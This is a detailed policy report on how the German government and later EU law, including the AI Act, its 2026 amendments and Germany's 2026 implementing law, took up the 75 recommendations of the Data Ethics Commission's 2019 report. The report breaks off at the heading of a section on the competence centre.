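# How the German federal government followed up the Data Ethics Commission's 2019 report

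## The 2019 report and the ministries' first replies

In 2018 the German federal government appointed the Data Ethics Commission (Datenethikkommission), an expert body, to advise it on data, algorithms and artificial intelligence. On 23 October 2019 the commission delivered a 240-page report with 75 recommendations. They range from a criminal ban on re-identifying people in anonymised data to an EU regulation that would tie the rules for an algorithmic system to the harm it could do. The government gave its main answers in a December 2020 update of its AI strategy and in the Data Strategy of January 2021. EU law, above all the AI Act of 2024, has since addressed some of the same issues.

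### The mandate

In their coalition agreement of early 2018, the Christian Democrats (CDU and CSU) and the Social Democrats (SPD) pledged to set up a commission that would propose, within one year, a framework for data policy and for dealing with algorithms, AI and digital innovation. The interior ministry and the ministry of justice and consumer protection took the lead. In June 2018 they gave the future commission a list of questions on algorithmic forecasts and decisions, AI, and data. The government appointed 16 members on 18 July, and they started work on 4 September.

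According to the Federal Ministry of the Interior and Community's page *Data Ethics Commission*, the commission was an independent expert body that would recommend action to the two ministries and suggest possible legislation. Its advice was not binding, so the government could take up a recommendation, postpone it or ignore it.

Marit Hansen, the data protection commissioner of the state of Schleswig-Holstein and a member of the commission, described its work in FIfF-Kommunikation (2020), the magazine of an association of computer professionals. Despite the commission's name, few members had a solid training in ethics, and lawyers were the largest group. Three seats belonged to institutions: the consumer federation (vzbv), the Federation of German Industries and the Federal Data Protection Commissioner. All the members, including both federations, adopted the recommendations by consensus.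 The report was therefore a compromise, and the government could hardly justify inaction by saying that business had been left out.

Hansen also named two limits that matter for judging the follow-up. The report contains no draft laws, so a ministry would have to turn each recommendation into one. Some recommendations also lie outside federal powers and concern the German states or the European Commission. On its own, the federal government could only argue for these elsewhere.

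### The five-level risk model

About half of the recommendations deal with data and the rest with algorithmic systems. The commission chose the term "algorithmic systems" because it did not want rules that applied only to AI. It regarded AI as one kind of algorithmic system among several, with much the same ethical and legal problems as the others.

The commission based that half on a risk model, drawn as a pyramid in which the rules tighten as a system's potential for harm grows. Potential for harm means the likelihood of harm combined with its severity. Severity depends on which rights are at stake, how badly a wrong decision could hurt one person, how many people it could reach and what it could do to society as a whole. Likelihood depends, among other things, on how large a part the algorithm plays in the decision and on whether anyone can reverse the result. It can also matter whether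 a public authority or a company with market power runs the system.

Level 1 covers applications with little or no potential for harm. They need no special control beyond the general quality requirements that also apply to products without algorithms. Regulation starts at level 2, for systems with some potential for harm. Here the commission suggested checks after the fact, a published risk assessment, disclosure to supervisors and rights to information for the people affected. Level 3 covers regular or clear potential for harm, which may also justify an approval procedure before use. At level 4, where the potential is serious, operators might also have to publish the factors that enter a calculation, their weights, the underlying data and the decision model. A supervisor could also monitor the system continuously through a live interface. The commission wanted a full or partial ban on level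 5 applications, whose potential for harm is unacceptable.

Hansen used the spam filter as an example. Most people do not understand how theirs works, but she did not think they should give it up for that reason, because it can move suspect mail to a folder that the user checks from time to time. She called it less critical, in contrast to systems that can injure or kill. She did not assign it a level, but by the commission's criteria it would be at or near the lowest one, because a mistake does little harm and the user can undo it.

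The commission offered the five levels as a first step. It left the legislature to define the test for assigning a system to a level (recommendation 37). It wanted the scheme set out in an EU regulation covering algorithmic systems in every sector, followed by more specific rules for each sector (recommendation 43).

### Nine groups of recommendations

The 75 recommendations are too many to trace one by one through later strategies and laws. The nine groups followed here come from *Evaluierung* (2021), a review of the follow-up from the consumer's point of view by the consumer federation vzbv. The federation chose them for their importance to consumers. They cover ten of the 75 numbered recommendations and do not represent the rest.

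- Profiling and scoring (3 and 51). This is the automated analysis of a person's data to predict behaviour or assign a rating, such as a credit score. The commission asked for a far more concrete legal framework for it, as part of a wider tightening of the law that also took in the trade in data. Recommendation 51 adds minimum technical and mathematical guarantees that results are correct and lawful, for example through rules on data quality. It applies to algorithmic systems generally, and scoring is only one case.
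- Anonymisation (20). The commission wanted standards for removing identities from data, and a legal presumption that whoever keeps to the standard is no longer handling personal data. Criminal penalties for de-anonymisation, which means linking such data back to a particular person, would back this up.
- Data trustees and personal information management systems (21). A data trustee manages access to data on behalf of others. Through a personal information management system, or PIMS, people manage their consent and their other data protection rights. The commission asked the government to fund research and development on both. It warned that they would not develop fairly without European rules, because an intermediary may claim to act for the user while serving its own interests.
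- Data portability (22). The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people take the data they have provided to one company and move it to another. The commission recommended codes of conduct and standard data formats for each industry, and a careful study of how the right affects the market.
- The risk model (36). Strictly, number 36 asks only for rules that grow with the potential for harm. The five levels themselves are in 39 to 42.
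- Labelling (45). From level 2 upwards, operators would have to make clear when and to what extent they use an algorithmic system. Where people could mistake a machine for a human being in an ethically relevant way, the duty would apply at every level.
- Individual explanation (47). In certain areas it may be right to make an operator explain a particular decision to the person concerned, in addition to the general logic of the system. The commission also wanted the government to fund research on making such systems explainable.
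- Published impact assessments (49). From level 2 upwards, the law should require operators to assess a system's risks and publish the result, even if the system uses no personal data. The assessment would cover dangers such as discrimination and loss of property, and would take in measures of quality and fairness such as error rates for particular groups of people.
- Documentation and logging (50). Operators need clear rules on what to record about their data sets and models and how long to keep it. For sensitive applications the commission wanted a duty to log the program runs that could cause lasting harm, in enough detail for a supervisor to follow them later.

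These requests differ a good deal in force. Numbers 45 and 49 describe legal duties, whereas 47 is hedged with "in certain areas" and "may". In number 22, the commission partly advised restraint, opposing any hasty extension of portability, such as to real-time transfers, until the market study was done. A government that left the right to portability unchanged would have followed that part of the advice.

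The nine groups in the consumer selection also leave out much of the report, including liability for damage (72 to 75), the use of algorithms by public authorities (68 to 71), media platforms with power over public debate (65 to 67), the use of personal data in research (16 to 19) and a proposed national centre of expertise to help the supervisory authorities (56).

This report classes each group of recommendations as adopted, deferred or dropped. A recommendation counts as adopted if it is in force as law or running as a programme, deferred if the government left it to a review or a later proposal, and dropped if it is absent from later plans or the government abandoned it. A common form of deferral in German government papers is the *Prüfauftrag*, a commitment to examine whether to act, which is weaker than a promise to act. The labels don't indicate cause, so a recommendation can count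 as adopted because the EU passed a law that it would have passed anyway.

### The first replies, July 2018 to November 2019

The federal government made its earliest commitment before the report was written. On 18 July 2018, the day it appointed the commission, it published key points for its AI strategy (Bundesregierung, 2018). In one sentence among the aims, it promised to take up the commission's recommendations in drafting and carrying out the strategy.

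Half of that promise was hard to keep, because the government meant to finish the strategy by the end of November 2018 and the commission's report was not due until autumn 2019. The report could therefore affect only how ministries carried out the strategy, or a later revision of it. The promise also covered recommendations that nobody had yet written, so it committed the government to none in particular. The key points were more guarded about the law itself, where the government would only examine whether the legal framework needed further development. It did plan to promote methods for checking and tracing algorithmic decisions, which is close to the research funding that the commission later requested in number 47.

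Fifteen months later, on 23 October 2019, the commission presented its report at the justice ministry in Berlin to Christine Lambrecht (SPD), the justice minister, and Günter Krings (CDU), parliamentary state secretary at the interior ministry. The programme listed both on a panel with the commission's two spokeswomen, a senior official of the European Commission, the director of the EU's fundamental rights agency and a former constitutional judge. The University of Cologne's announcement that day, *The Data Ethics Commission presents its Opinion to the German Federal Government*, quotes only Christiane Woopen, one of the two spokeswomen, and contains no statement from either politician. Woopen compared the report to the construction plan for a bridge that politics, business and science now had to build.

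Ulrich Kelber, the Federal Data Protection Commissioner, made a clearer appeal to the government the same day. In the BfDI's *Report of the Data Ethics Commission strengthens Data Protection* (2019), a press release from his office, he said he hoped the government would implement the findings as guiding principles of its data policy. Kelber had sat on the commission, and his office supervises data protection independently of the ministries, so his appeal doesn't show what the government intended.

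On 6 November 2019, two weeks after the ceremony, the federal government gave the Bundestag, the federal parliament, a written answer to three questions from the parliamentary group of the AfD, a right-wing opposition party. The AfD had asked whether the commission had met monthly, held two public events and finished its final report, all milestones that the government had set in its general digital strategy. The government answered yes to each question, and the Bundestag printed the exchange as paper 19/14958. The government took no position on any of the commission's recommendations, but the AfD had not asked for one.

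The first government paper with any bearing on the substance of the report was a set of key points for a data strategy (Bundestag paper 19/16075). The government adopted them on 18 November 2019, according to the research service of the Deutscher Bundestag. The Bundesregierung (2019) mentioned the Data Ethics Commission twice in the key points. It said it would take the commission's recommendations into account in preparing the strategy, alongside those of a commission on competition law and other expert reports. It also said it would take the Data Ethics Commission's results into account when reviewing the legal framework for data-driven services and business models.

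Three of the nine groups appear in these key points. On anonymisation, the government would review the legal requirements and support research into new and secure methods, but the key points do not mention a criminal ban on de-anonymisation. The government would also analyse what data trustees could contribute to voluntary data sharing. The key points on portability come closest to what the commission had asked for. The government would support research into workable methods and look at how standards and codes of conduct could help.

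Most of this is commitments to review. In the part on access to data, which covers anonymisation and trustees, the government listed six measures. In two of them it promised to act, by supporting data infrastructure and research. In the other four it undertook to clarify, analyse, work out or examine something. By the definitions above, trustees and the legal side of anonymisation counted as deferred at the end of 2019.

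The other six groups, from profiling and scoring to logging, do not appear in the key points. It was too early to conclude that the government had dropped them, because the paper outlined a data strategy, and the rules for algorithmic systems belonged more naturally in the AI strategy, where the government had made its promise of July 2018.

The government planned to have the data strategy ready by spring 2020, after a broad public consultation, but the cabinet did not adopt it until 27 January 2021. According to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 73. Sitzung* (2021), the transcript of a public hearing, the committee on digital affairs had the key points of November 2019 on its agenda on 24 February 2021, four weeks after the cabinet adopted the strategy.

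## What the government's two strategies promised

The federal government revised its AI strategy fourteen months after the Data Ethics Commission reported, and adopted the Data Strategy in January 2021. Both papers are statements of intent and changed no law. They mix promises to act with commitments to review, sometimes on the same subject a few pages apart.

### The AI strategy update of December 2020

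The German Federal Government (2020) drew on seven expert forums to prepare the update, with participants from business, science, politics and society. The forums covered research, the transfer of research into business, networked manufacturing, mobility, health and long-term care, the environment, and the regulatory framework for AI at work and in society. The government asked the experts to assess progress since 2018, identify new developments and recommend action. It therefore gathered new advice, mostly on research and industry, rather than working through the commission's recommendations.

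The largest change was in the budget. In June 2020, as part of its response to the pandemic, the governing coalition raised planned AI spending up to 2025 from 3 to 5 billion euros. The extra money was meant mainly for supercomputers, access to data, AI research centres and hubs linking those centres with regional businesses. In December the government was still drafting a plan to divide it. Ministries would have to offset any further costs permanently with savings elsewhere.

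The update mentions the Data Ethics Commission once, in a survey of developments since 2018. The sentence gives the date of the commission's report and the number of recommendations, but not what the government planned to do with them. The same survey describes how the government used the work of two other bodies. A competition bill that the cabinet had adopted in September 2020 took up several proposals from the expert commission on competition law, and the government wrote that it was using relevant input from the Bundestag's study commission on AI "in all fields of action".

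The government had promised in July 2018 to take up the commission's recommendations in the AI strategy, and the update was the first version of the strategy published after the commission's final report. Officials may have drawn on the report without crediting it, but the update's text alone does not show that any measure came from the commission.

The chapter on the regulatory framework takes up less than two of the update's 30 pages. Its most relevant passage calls for transparency and traceability in proportion to the risks of an AI application and, "if necessary", for a control structure and ways to verify results. This is the basic idea of recommendation 36, that rules should be stricter where the potential for harm is greater. However, the chapter sets out no levels of risk, no test for assigning a system to one, and no duties for each level. The idea could also have come from the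 European Commission, which had proposed risk-based rules in its White Paper on AI of February 2020. The German government referred to that paper in the same chapter.

The government welcomed the European Commission's plan to check whether existing EU law covered the risks of AI, and it supported common European principles for trustworthy AI. It also wanted regulation to encourage rather than hamper innovation where AI had great potential. It wrote that effective protection against discrimination "needs to be ensured" and recommended diverse development teams, but it announced no legislation on this.

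An annex lists nine next steps on regulation. Several are commitments to review. The government would examine whether existing law was adequate, as its contribution to the AI legislation that the European Commission had announced, and would map where labour, social or environmental law might need to change. Other steps go further:

- The government would have test criteria developed for AI systems, covering transparency, explainability and non-discrimination among other properties. They would build on a standardisation roadmap that the German standards bodies DIN and DKE had drawn up on its behalf.
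- It would set up a central body to certify AI systems that the security authorities use for public security tasks.
- It would start a dialogue on quality assurance for AI, especially in healthcare and autonomous systems, and define "possible red lines".

The test criteria come closest to what the commission wanted on explanation (47) and on guarantees of correct results (51). But a technical standard does not by itself oblige operators to do anything, and it gives no rights to the people affected by a decision. The certification body resembles the approval procedure that the commission suggested from level 3 upwards, though only for one group of users. The red lines resemble the ban at level 5, but the government had not said where it might draw them.

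The update contains no plan for labelling, published assessments of the risks to people, or logging. The government did intend to develop an impact assessment for AI, but it was to cover effects on the environment. Because the government expected an AI law from the European Commission, these three groups of recommendations counted as deferred rather than dropped at the end of 2020.

### How the Data Strategy was organised

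The cabinet adopted the Data Strategy after an online public consultation in 2020 and a series of expert discussions. The *Data Strategy of the Federal German Government* (2021) cites the consultation's results mainly where they support more data sharing. For example, 82 percent of the scientific institutions that took part used data-sharing platforms, compared with 58 percent of all participants. About three quarters of the participants thought open government data would need more investment in staff and technology. They also complained that schools taught too little about data. None of the published results concerns scoring, de-anonymisation or consent, so they do not show what the participants thought of the commission's main requests.

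The strategy has four areas of action:

1. better data infrastructure and secure access to data
2. more innovative and responsible use of data
3. better data skills and a new "data culture"
4. a federal government that leads by example in using data

Its overall aim was to increase the provision and use of data significantly, while ensuring fair participation, preventing data monopolies and countering misuse. Almost everything in it that relates to the nine groups is in the second area.

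An appendix of almost 40 pages lists some 240 measures, nearly all with the ministry in charge and a status, usually "ongoing" or "planned". This makes the strategy easier to check than the AI update, because it shows who was responsible for what. There are a few gaps. For example, the ministry responsible for a planned map of data skills in the ministries is listed only as "open".

More than 40 of the measures concern publicly funded data and open government data, including the digitisation of library catalogues and film archives, while the chapter on protecting citizens' interests in the data economy has seven. Three of those seven are information projects for consumers: digital help for older people, a website that tests apps, and a platform for users of voice assistants. The other four are a change to the law, a research project and two reviews.

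The strategy listed ministries beside its measures but did not guarantee the money for them. Under its funding clause, a measure whose costs went beyond the financial plan up to 2024 and the pandemic stimulus package could go ahead only if the ministries offset the extra costs "directly, in full and on a long-term basis", with savings from their own budgets or the same policy area. The appendix gives no sums for individual measures, so it does not show which of them depended on such savings. The clause mattered most for grants and new institutions, and less for reviews, which cost little and could go ahead whatever the state of a ministry's budget.

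### The promise to "incorporate the recommendations"

The Data Strategy mentions the Data Ethics Commission three times. In the introduction, the government credited the commission's report with making clear that society should keep debating questions of data ethics and that legislators should consider them. At the start of the second area of action, the government promised to "incorporate the recommendations" of the Data Ethics Commission, the Digital Council and the expert commission on competition law. The third mention concerns personal information management systems.

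The promise is weaker in German. In the *Datenstrategie der Bundesregierung* (2021), the version that went to the Bundestag, the government undertook to "miteinbeziehen" the three bodies' "Vorschläge", which roughly means to consider their proposals along with other things. An official could keep that promise by reading a proposal and deciding against it. The promise is hardly stronger than the commitment in the November 2019 key points to take the recommendations into account.

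The commission does not appear in the appendix of measures. The government assigned no ministry to review the 75 recommendations and set no date for saying which it accepted. The only way to test the promise is therefore to compare the individual measures with the recommendations.

### Anonymisation and data trustees

On anonymisation, both the government and the commission said that companies and public bodies often did not know whether their data still counted as personal, and that some left it unused for fear of penalties. The commission mainly proposed legal remedies: a presumption in favour of those who followed a standard, and criminal penalties for de-anonymisation.

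The government chose research instead. It promised that the research ministry would set up a network on anonymisation, which would also advise public authorities and businesses, and fund work on methods, including privacy in machine learning. Both measures were still at the planning stage. The government wanted to make Germany a world leader in this research by "institutional, organisational and legal measures", but none of the five measures listed under anonymisation and technical data protection is a new legal rule.

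One of the five could easily be mistaken for a promise, because its title in the English appendix, "Trial establishment of a network of testing and certification laboratories", sounds like a pilot project. These laboratories would check whether products and services comply with data protection law. According to the description below the title, however, the government was only reviewing whether to establish such a network. The verb in the German text is "prüfen", to examine.

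The strategy contains neither the legal presumption nor a ban on de-anonymisation. According to its glossary, data also count as anonymous if someone could identify the person only by illegal means. Whether data are anonymous therefore depends partly on what the law forbids. A criminal ban would have fitted the government's definition and made it clearer which data are anonymous.

The government's promises on data trustees matched the commission's recommendations much more closely. The commission had asked for research funding and European rules, and the government promised both. The research ministry would hold a competition for ideas and start a programme to develop and test trustee models. The economics ministry would support the EU's planned Data Governance Act and press for quality criteria, above all that trustees be neutral and economically independent. The government was also working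 on criteria for accrediting or certifying trustees.

The commission and the government had somewhat different reasons for wanting data trustees. The commission had worried about intermediaries with conflicts of interest, while the government began by complaining that companies share too little data. It cited a 2017 survey by the consultancy PwC in which 83 percent of companies shared data with customers, but only 21 percent with other companies and 15 percent with competitors. The government wanted trustees to make such exchanges easier, and its "key priority" was that they should not add bureaucracy. It also said trustees could help consumers exercise their rights, for instance to have data corrected or erased.

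### From recommendation to measure: the case of PIMS

Personal information management systems (PIMS) are the only subject on which the government said it would build on the commission's proposals, so they are the best case for tracing a recommendation from the report to the government's list of measures. The table compares the main points of recommendation 21 with the government's aims and the measures it then listed.

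| | Commission, recommendation 21 | Aims in the Data Strategy | Measures in the Data Strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | The government should fund research and development | The government wants to "establish" PIMS | Research on managing consent online; funding for data trustees in general |
| Legal rules | Fair development needs European rules | The government is reviewing a "concrete legal framework" | Review of a national regulation; European criteria for data trustees |
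| Conflicts of interest | Users need protection from intermediaries that pursue their own interests | PIMS must work exclusively in the user's interest | No such condition in the PIMS measure |

The government addressed the commission's central concern, its warning about intermediaries, by requiring that a PIMS work exclusively for the person whose data it manages. It made this condition more specific by adding that private operators of data trustees must not profit from the commercial use of the data. This was demanding because it ruled out an obvious source of income for such a service.

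The commitment weakened over the course of the strategy. In the chapter on personal data, the government wrote that it wanted to establish PIMS. In the chapter on data trustees, 15 pages later, it was reviewing whether to create a legal framework for them. The measure in the appendix is a review of a regulation that would make it easier for consumers to exercise their rights. That entry omits the conditions on independence and profit and the reference to the commission.

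The proposed rules also moved from European law to a national regulation. The government did want the Data Governance Act to set criteria for all kinds of trustees, but it emphasized those that serve businesses. In January 2021, Recommendation 21 was partly on its way to adoption through the planned funding and the EU legislation, but the specific rules for PIMS were deferred.

### Paying with data, discrimination and data ownership

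The clearest legislative promise for consumers concerned digital products that people get in exchange for personal data instead of money. The justice ministry was to add rules to the Civil Code that would strengthen consumers' position in such contracts. The government had little choice, because a 2019 EU directive on digital content already required the change. This promise falls outside the nine groups.

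The government acknowledged in plain terms that automated decisions can discriminate. It wrote that such discrimination "is real" and could affect even people who had never provided any data. The two measures that followed were both reviews:

- The justice ministry would examine whether requirements for training data, or better enforcement of the law, could counter discrimination by algorithms. The summary in the appendix mentions only the training data.
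- The family ministry, together with the Federal Anti-Discrimination Agency, would review how to prevent discrimination that results from analysing aggregated, anonymous or synthetic data, and whether legislation could include effective safeguards.

Both reviews were listed as "planned", so neither had begun. The second concerned a real gap in data protection law, which covers personal data, while a company can also use patterns in anonymous data to put a whole group of people at a disadvantage. For a similar reason, the commission had wanted risk assessments for algorithmic systems that use no personal data. The labour ministry also planned a research project on the quality of training and test data, to produce practical criteria for avoiding discrimination and wrong decisions. The project came close to the rules on data quality in recommendation 51, but it was research and covered only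 social and work settings.

The government was "expressly against" creating "data ownership", meaning a property right in data. It preferred to enforce existing rights better and to look for a legal framework that would give more people access to non-personal data. The commission had also opposed exclusive ownership rights in data. German law contained no such right, so no ministry had to do anything to carry out this position.

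### Recommendations without a matching measure

The most striking omission from the Data Strategy is any measure to tighten the rules on profiling and scoring. In the introduction, the German Federal Government wrote that the use of both to predict and control behaviour must be scrutinised "and, if necessary, restricted". In the chapter on citizens' interests, it warned that companies could use profiles to influence what people buy and that profiling and scoring could lead to discrimination. The glossary defines both terms and refers to the existing provision on scoring in the Federal Data Protection Act. The closest measure is a research project on how commonly companies vary prices and products according to customers' data, after which the labour ministry would review whether a social policy response was needed. The commission had asked for a far more concrete legal framework, but the government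 did not commit to reviewing one.

The strategies promised a little more on data portability. The government regarded common formats and technical standards as important, and it wanted the EU to make switching between cloud providers easier. The economics ministry also planned a study of competition in data markets, including ways to make systems work together, which partly covered the market study in recommendation 22. The government planned no codes of conduct on portability for individual industries, although it had said in November 2019 that it would look at how such codes could help. The only new GDPR codes of conduct it proposed concerned the reuse of health data. It left the right to portability unchanged, in line with the commission's advice not to extend it hastily.

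For algorithmic systems, the Data Strategy adds almost nothing to the AI update. The government counted "careful documentation" and transparent analysis as part of responsible data use, but listed no measure requiring operators to keep records, label a system, explain a decision or publish a risk assessment. Neither strategy includes the five-level risk model. Such rules did not appear until the European Commission's proposal of April 2021.

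The government had little time left to act on the measures still under review in January 2021. A federal election followed that September, and the next government adopted its own data strategy in August 2023.

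## What became law and what was set up

On 2 March 2021, five weeks after the cabinet adopted the Data Strategy, the Bundestag's research service answered a member's question about how far the government had carried it out. Most of the legal changes described in its paper, *Stand der Umsetzung der Datenstrategie der Bundesregierung* (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2021), were still plans. One exception was an amendment to competition law that created a limited right of access to data. The paper summarises selected measures and refers to the strategy's own list for the status of the rest. It also mentions a complaint that the strategy had no precise timetable.

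Most of the binding rules came later, from the EU. EU regulations apply in Germany without a national law, so the Bundestag mainly had to name authorities and set some of the fines.

### Paying with data, and consent services

The Data Strategy's promise on products supplied in exchange for personal data quickly became law. The Bundestag changed the Civil Code in June 2021, and the new rules took effect on 1 January 2022, the date set by EU Directive 2019/770. Consumers who get an app in exchange for their data have much the same rights as those who pay money. The product must work as agreed, and the provider must supply updates. After the contract ends, consumers can ask for content they created, in a common machine-readable format. This adds a little to data portability, because the GDPR's portability right covers only personal data.

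Germany regulated personal information management systems (PIMS) in the telecommunications and telemedia data protection act (TTDSG), which has been in force since December 2021 and was renamed in 2024. The act provides for officially recognised consent management services, which store a user's decisions about cookies and similar techniques and pass them on to websites. To be eligible, a service must have no economic interest in the user's consent or in the data it manages. This condition meets the Data Ethics Commission's main concern about such intermediaries, which was that they might serve their own interests.

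The Bundestag left the details to an ordinance, which took effect only on 1 April 2025. The Federal Data Protection Commissioner recognised the first service that October. The scheme is narrower than the commission had in mind, because it covers consent to storing or reading information on a user's device but not other data protection rights, such as having data corrected or erased. Websites can also choose whether to work with a recognised service.

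### Data intermediaries and portability

The main law on data trustees is the EU's Data Governance Act, which has applied since 24 September 2023. A company that arranges data sharing between others must run that business through a separate legal entity and may not use the data for its own purposes. If it serves individuals, it must act in their best interest. The Data Ethics Commission had requested this kind of European rule in recommendation 21.

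The European Commission proposed the act in November 2020, two months before the German cabinet adopted the Data Strategy, so the act cannot have come from the strategy. The German government had promised its support but was still working on a provisional position in March 2021. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed repealing the act and moving a lighter version of its rules into another law, the Data Act.

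The EU went further on data portability than the Data Ethics Commission had advised. Since March 2024, the Digital Markets Act has required the largest platforms, which it calls gatekeepers, to let users transfer their data free of charge, continuously and in real time. The Data Ethics Commission had wanted a market study first because it feared that such a right could strengthen companies that were already powerful, but the act puts the duty only on gatekeepers.

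The Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025, covers data from connected products such as cars and household appliances. Users can have the data sent to another company, but not to a gatekeeper. This exclusion directly addresses the commission's concern. Neither act provides the industry codes of conduct that the commission recommended.

### De-anonymisation and scoring

The commission proposed a criminal ban on de-anonymisation, but the EU data laws of 2022 to 2024 created no general offence of this kind. vzbv reported in October 2021 that the European Parliament and the Council were discussing a ban while negotiating the Data Governance Act. The final act bans de-anonymisation only for people who reuse protected data held by public bodies.

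German law makes it a crime to re-identify people in certain kinds of data. The Federal Statistics Act already made this an offence for official statistics before the commission reported. Re-identifying people in health insurance data released for research is also an offence. These offences do not cover a company that buys anonymised location data and works out who the people are, though the company may be breaking data protection law.

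The government tried to introduce a new scoring rule but failed. In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the German credit agency Schufa, that calculating a credit score can itself count as an automated decision under the GDPR if a lender relies heavily on it. The ruling cast doubt on the existing scoring provision in the Federal Data Protection Act, and in February 2024 the cabinet adopted a bill to replace it. The bill would have barred companies from using certain data for scoring, including addresses and information from social networks, but it lapsed when the governing coalition collapsed and the Bundestag's term ended early.

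The Bundestag amended the Federal Data Protection Act again on 12 May 2026, through a law that also changed the Banking Act, according to citations in the Federal Law Gazette. The citations do not give the subject of the amendment, so they do not show whether it revived the scoring rule. The German government had also asked the European Commission to examine the GDPR for gaps in protection against scoring and profiling, as vzbv acknowledged in 2021.

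### The White Paper and Germany's reply

The European Commission published its White Paper on AI, *Weißbuch Zur Künstlichen Intelligenz*, on 19 February 2020, less than four months after the Data Ethics Commission reported. The paper cites the German five-level model, which runs from no regulation for the most harmless systems to a ban on the most dangerous, as an example of national thinking. It also warns that separate national initiatives could undermine legal certainty and public trust. The European Commission therefore used the German model partly as an argument for acting at EU level.

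Its own, simpler plan would apply new requirements only to high-risk AI. A system would normally count as high-risk only if both the sector and the intended use involved significant risks.

The federal government replied later in 2020 and asked for more than two risk levels. It doubted that existing law was enough for systems below the high-risk threshold. It wanted to grade systems by the severity and likelihood of harm, and saw no need for special controls on systems without any potential for harm. These positions match the Data Ethics Commission's model and use the same German term for potential for harm, *Schädigungspotenzial*, though the government did not credit the commission in this passage.

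The government also asked the European Commission to reconsider the double test of sector and use. It suggested a register of high-risk systems and a duty to report incidents, and wanted the EU to examine bans on certain applications.

The government was more cautious about transparency. It welcomed the idea that operators should inform users, but wanted further study of what they would have to disclose, and warned against high costs and interference with trade secrets. It agreed that additional labels "may be necessary" where people deal with a machine instead of a human. It mentioned impact assessment only in a list of possible principles and did not ask for a duty to publish the results. It was more willing to accept binding rules on documentation and the quality of training data.

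### The five levels and the AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the EU adopted it in June 2024. The European Commission had dropped its plan to regulate only high-risk systems, but the final law still has fewer risk levels than the German model.

| Data Ethics Commission | Main consequence it proposed | Nearest category in the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1: little or no potential for harm | No special control | Systems outside the listed categories, with almost no specific duties |
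| Level 2: some potential | Published risk assessment, disclosure to supervisors, information for those affected | Transparency duties for certain systems, such as chatbots and deepfakes (Article 50) |
| Level 3: regular or clear potential | Possible approval before use | High-risk systems, which need a conformity assessment before they reach the market |
| Level 4: serious potential | Possible publication of factors and weights, live monitoring | No separate category; the high-risk rules apply |
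| Level 5: unacceptable potential | Full or partial ban | Prohibited practices (Article 5) |

The EU AI Act matches the Data Ethics Commission's proposals well at the highest and lowest risk levels, but less well in between. Under Article 50, a company only has to tell people that they are dealing with AI or looking at AI-generated content, and need not publish a risk assessment. Most providers of high-risk systems outside regulated products check their own compliance, without approval by an authority.

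The AI Act sorts systems mainly by lists of uses, such as recruitment and credit assessment, whereas the commission proposed a general scale of potential harm. A harmful use missing from the lists is not subject to the stricter rules until the EU adds it. The act also covers only AI, so a simple scoring formula written entirely by people can fall outside it, though the commission's model would cover it.

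The lists can change, and in July 2026 the EU added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* in the Official Journal of the European Union (2026), also postponed much of the AI Act.

### The postponed deadlines

The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The amendment, in force since 27 July, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The new date for AI built into products already covered by EU safety law is 2 August 2028. The National Law Review lists credit assessment among the postponed uses, so the delay also affects the quality requirements closest to the commission's recommendation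 51 on scoring.

The legislators' two main reasons, given in the recitals, were that technical standards for high-risk systems were late and that the national authorities and testing arrangements were late too. Germany was among the countries that had missed the 2 August 2025 deadline for naming their authorities.

The Digital Omnibus left Article 50 of the EU AI Act mostly unchanged. The article's transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026, as COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* points out. However, providers of systems already on the market by then had until 2 December 2026 to mark generated content in a machine-readable form, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026).

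### Labelling, explanation, impact assessment and logging

Labelling (45) is the only one of these four recommendations with a substantial counterpart that already applies. Providers must design chatbots so that people know they are talking to a machine, unless this is obvious. The commission had wanted a similar exception for cases where people expect a machine, such as station announcements. The closest rule to its broader request on labelling is Article 26, which requires operators to tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps to make decisions about them, but this rule is among those postponed.

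Article 86 of the AI Act covers individual explanation (47). People can ask an operator to explain the role of a high-risk system in a decision that seriously affects them, and the main elements of that decision. This is close to the commission's proposal. The article is outside the chapter on high-risk systems but depends on that chapter's classification, so it will probably have little practical effect before December 2027. The GDPR already offers something similar. In February 2025 the EU Court of Justice ruled that people subject to automated decisions can demand an intelligible explanation of how the company actually used their data.

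The proposal for published impact assessments (49) was adopted less fully. Article 27 requires an assessment of the effects on fundamental rights, but only from public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. They must report the results to the supervisor. In the 2024 version of the act, only public authorities must also enter a summary in an EU database. A bank can therefore keep its assessment from the public, which defeats much of the commission's purpose.

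The rules on documentation and logging match the commission's recommendation (50) more closely. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically. Providers and operators must keep the logs for at least six months, and providers must keep technical documentation for ten years. These duties also start in December 2027 at the earliest.

### Germany's implementing law

The Bundestag was due to vote on the law implementing the EU's AI Act on 11 June 2026, according to *Deutsche Umsetzung des AI Acts kommt* (2026), a statement by the digital industry association Bitkom. The Bundesrat, which represents the states, approved the law in July after an attempt to send it to the mediation committee failed (Pappelbaum, *KI-Aufsicht in Deutschland*, 2026). The Federal Law Gazette published it on 28 July as the *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz*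 (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026), and it took effect the next day.

The main supervisor is the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal agency that also regulates telecommunications and energy networks. BaFin, the financial regulator, oversees AI in the financial services of the banks and insurers it regulates. State authorities supervise AI used by the states' public bodies. The law creates an independent chamber within the Bundesnetzagentur, made up of its president and vice-presidents, to supervise AI in sensitive areas such as law enforcement, migration and the courts.

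Supervisors may use programming interfaces and other remote access to inspect or test a system. This resembles the live interface that the commission suggested for level 4, although the law provides for inspections rather than continuous monitoring.

An operator that fails to explain a decision or carry out a required impact assessment, two duties the commission wanted, can be fined at most 50,000 euros. Breaches of the labelling rules can bring fines of up to 15 million euros, or 3 percent of worldwide turnover for a large company. Public bodies pay no fines, though they are among the main operators that must carry out impact assessments. If the Bundesnetzagentur suspects a breach by a federal tax authority, it needs the finance ministry's agreement to act, and if the two cannot agree in time, the ministry takes over the case.

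### The competence centre

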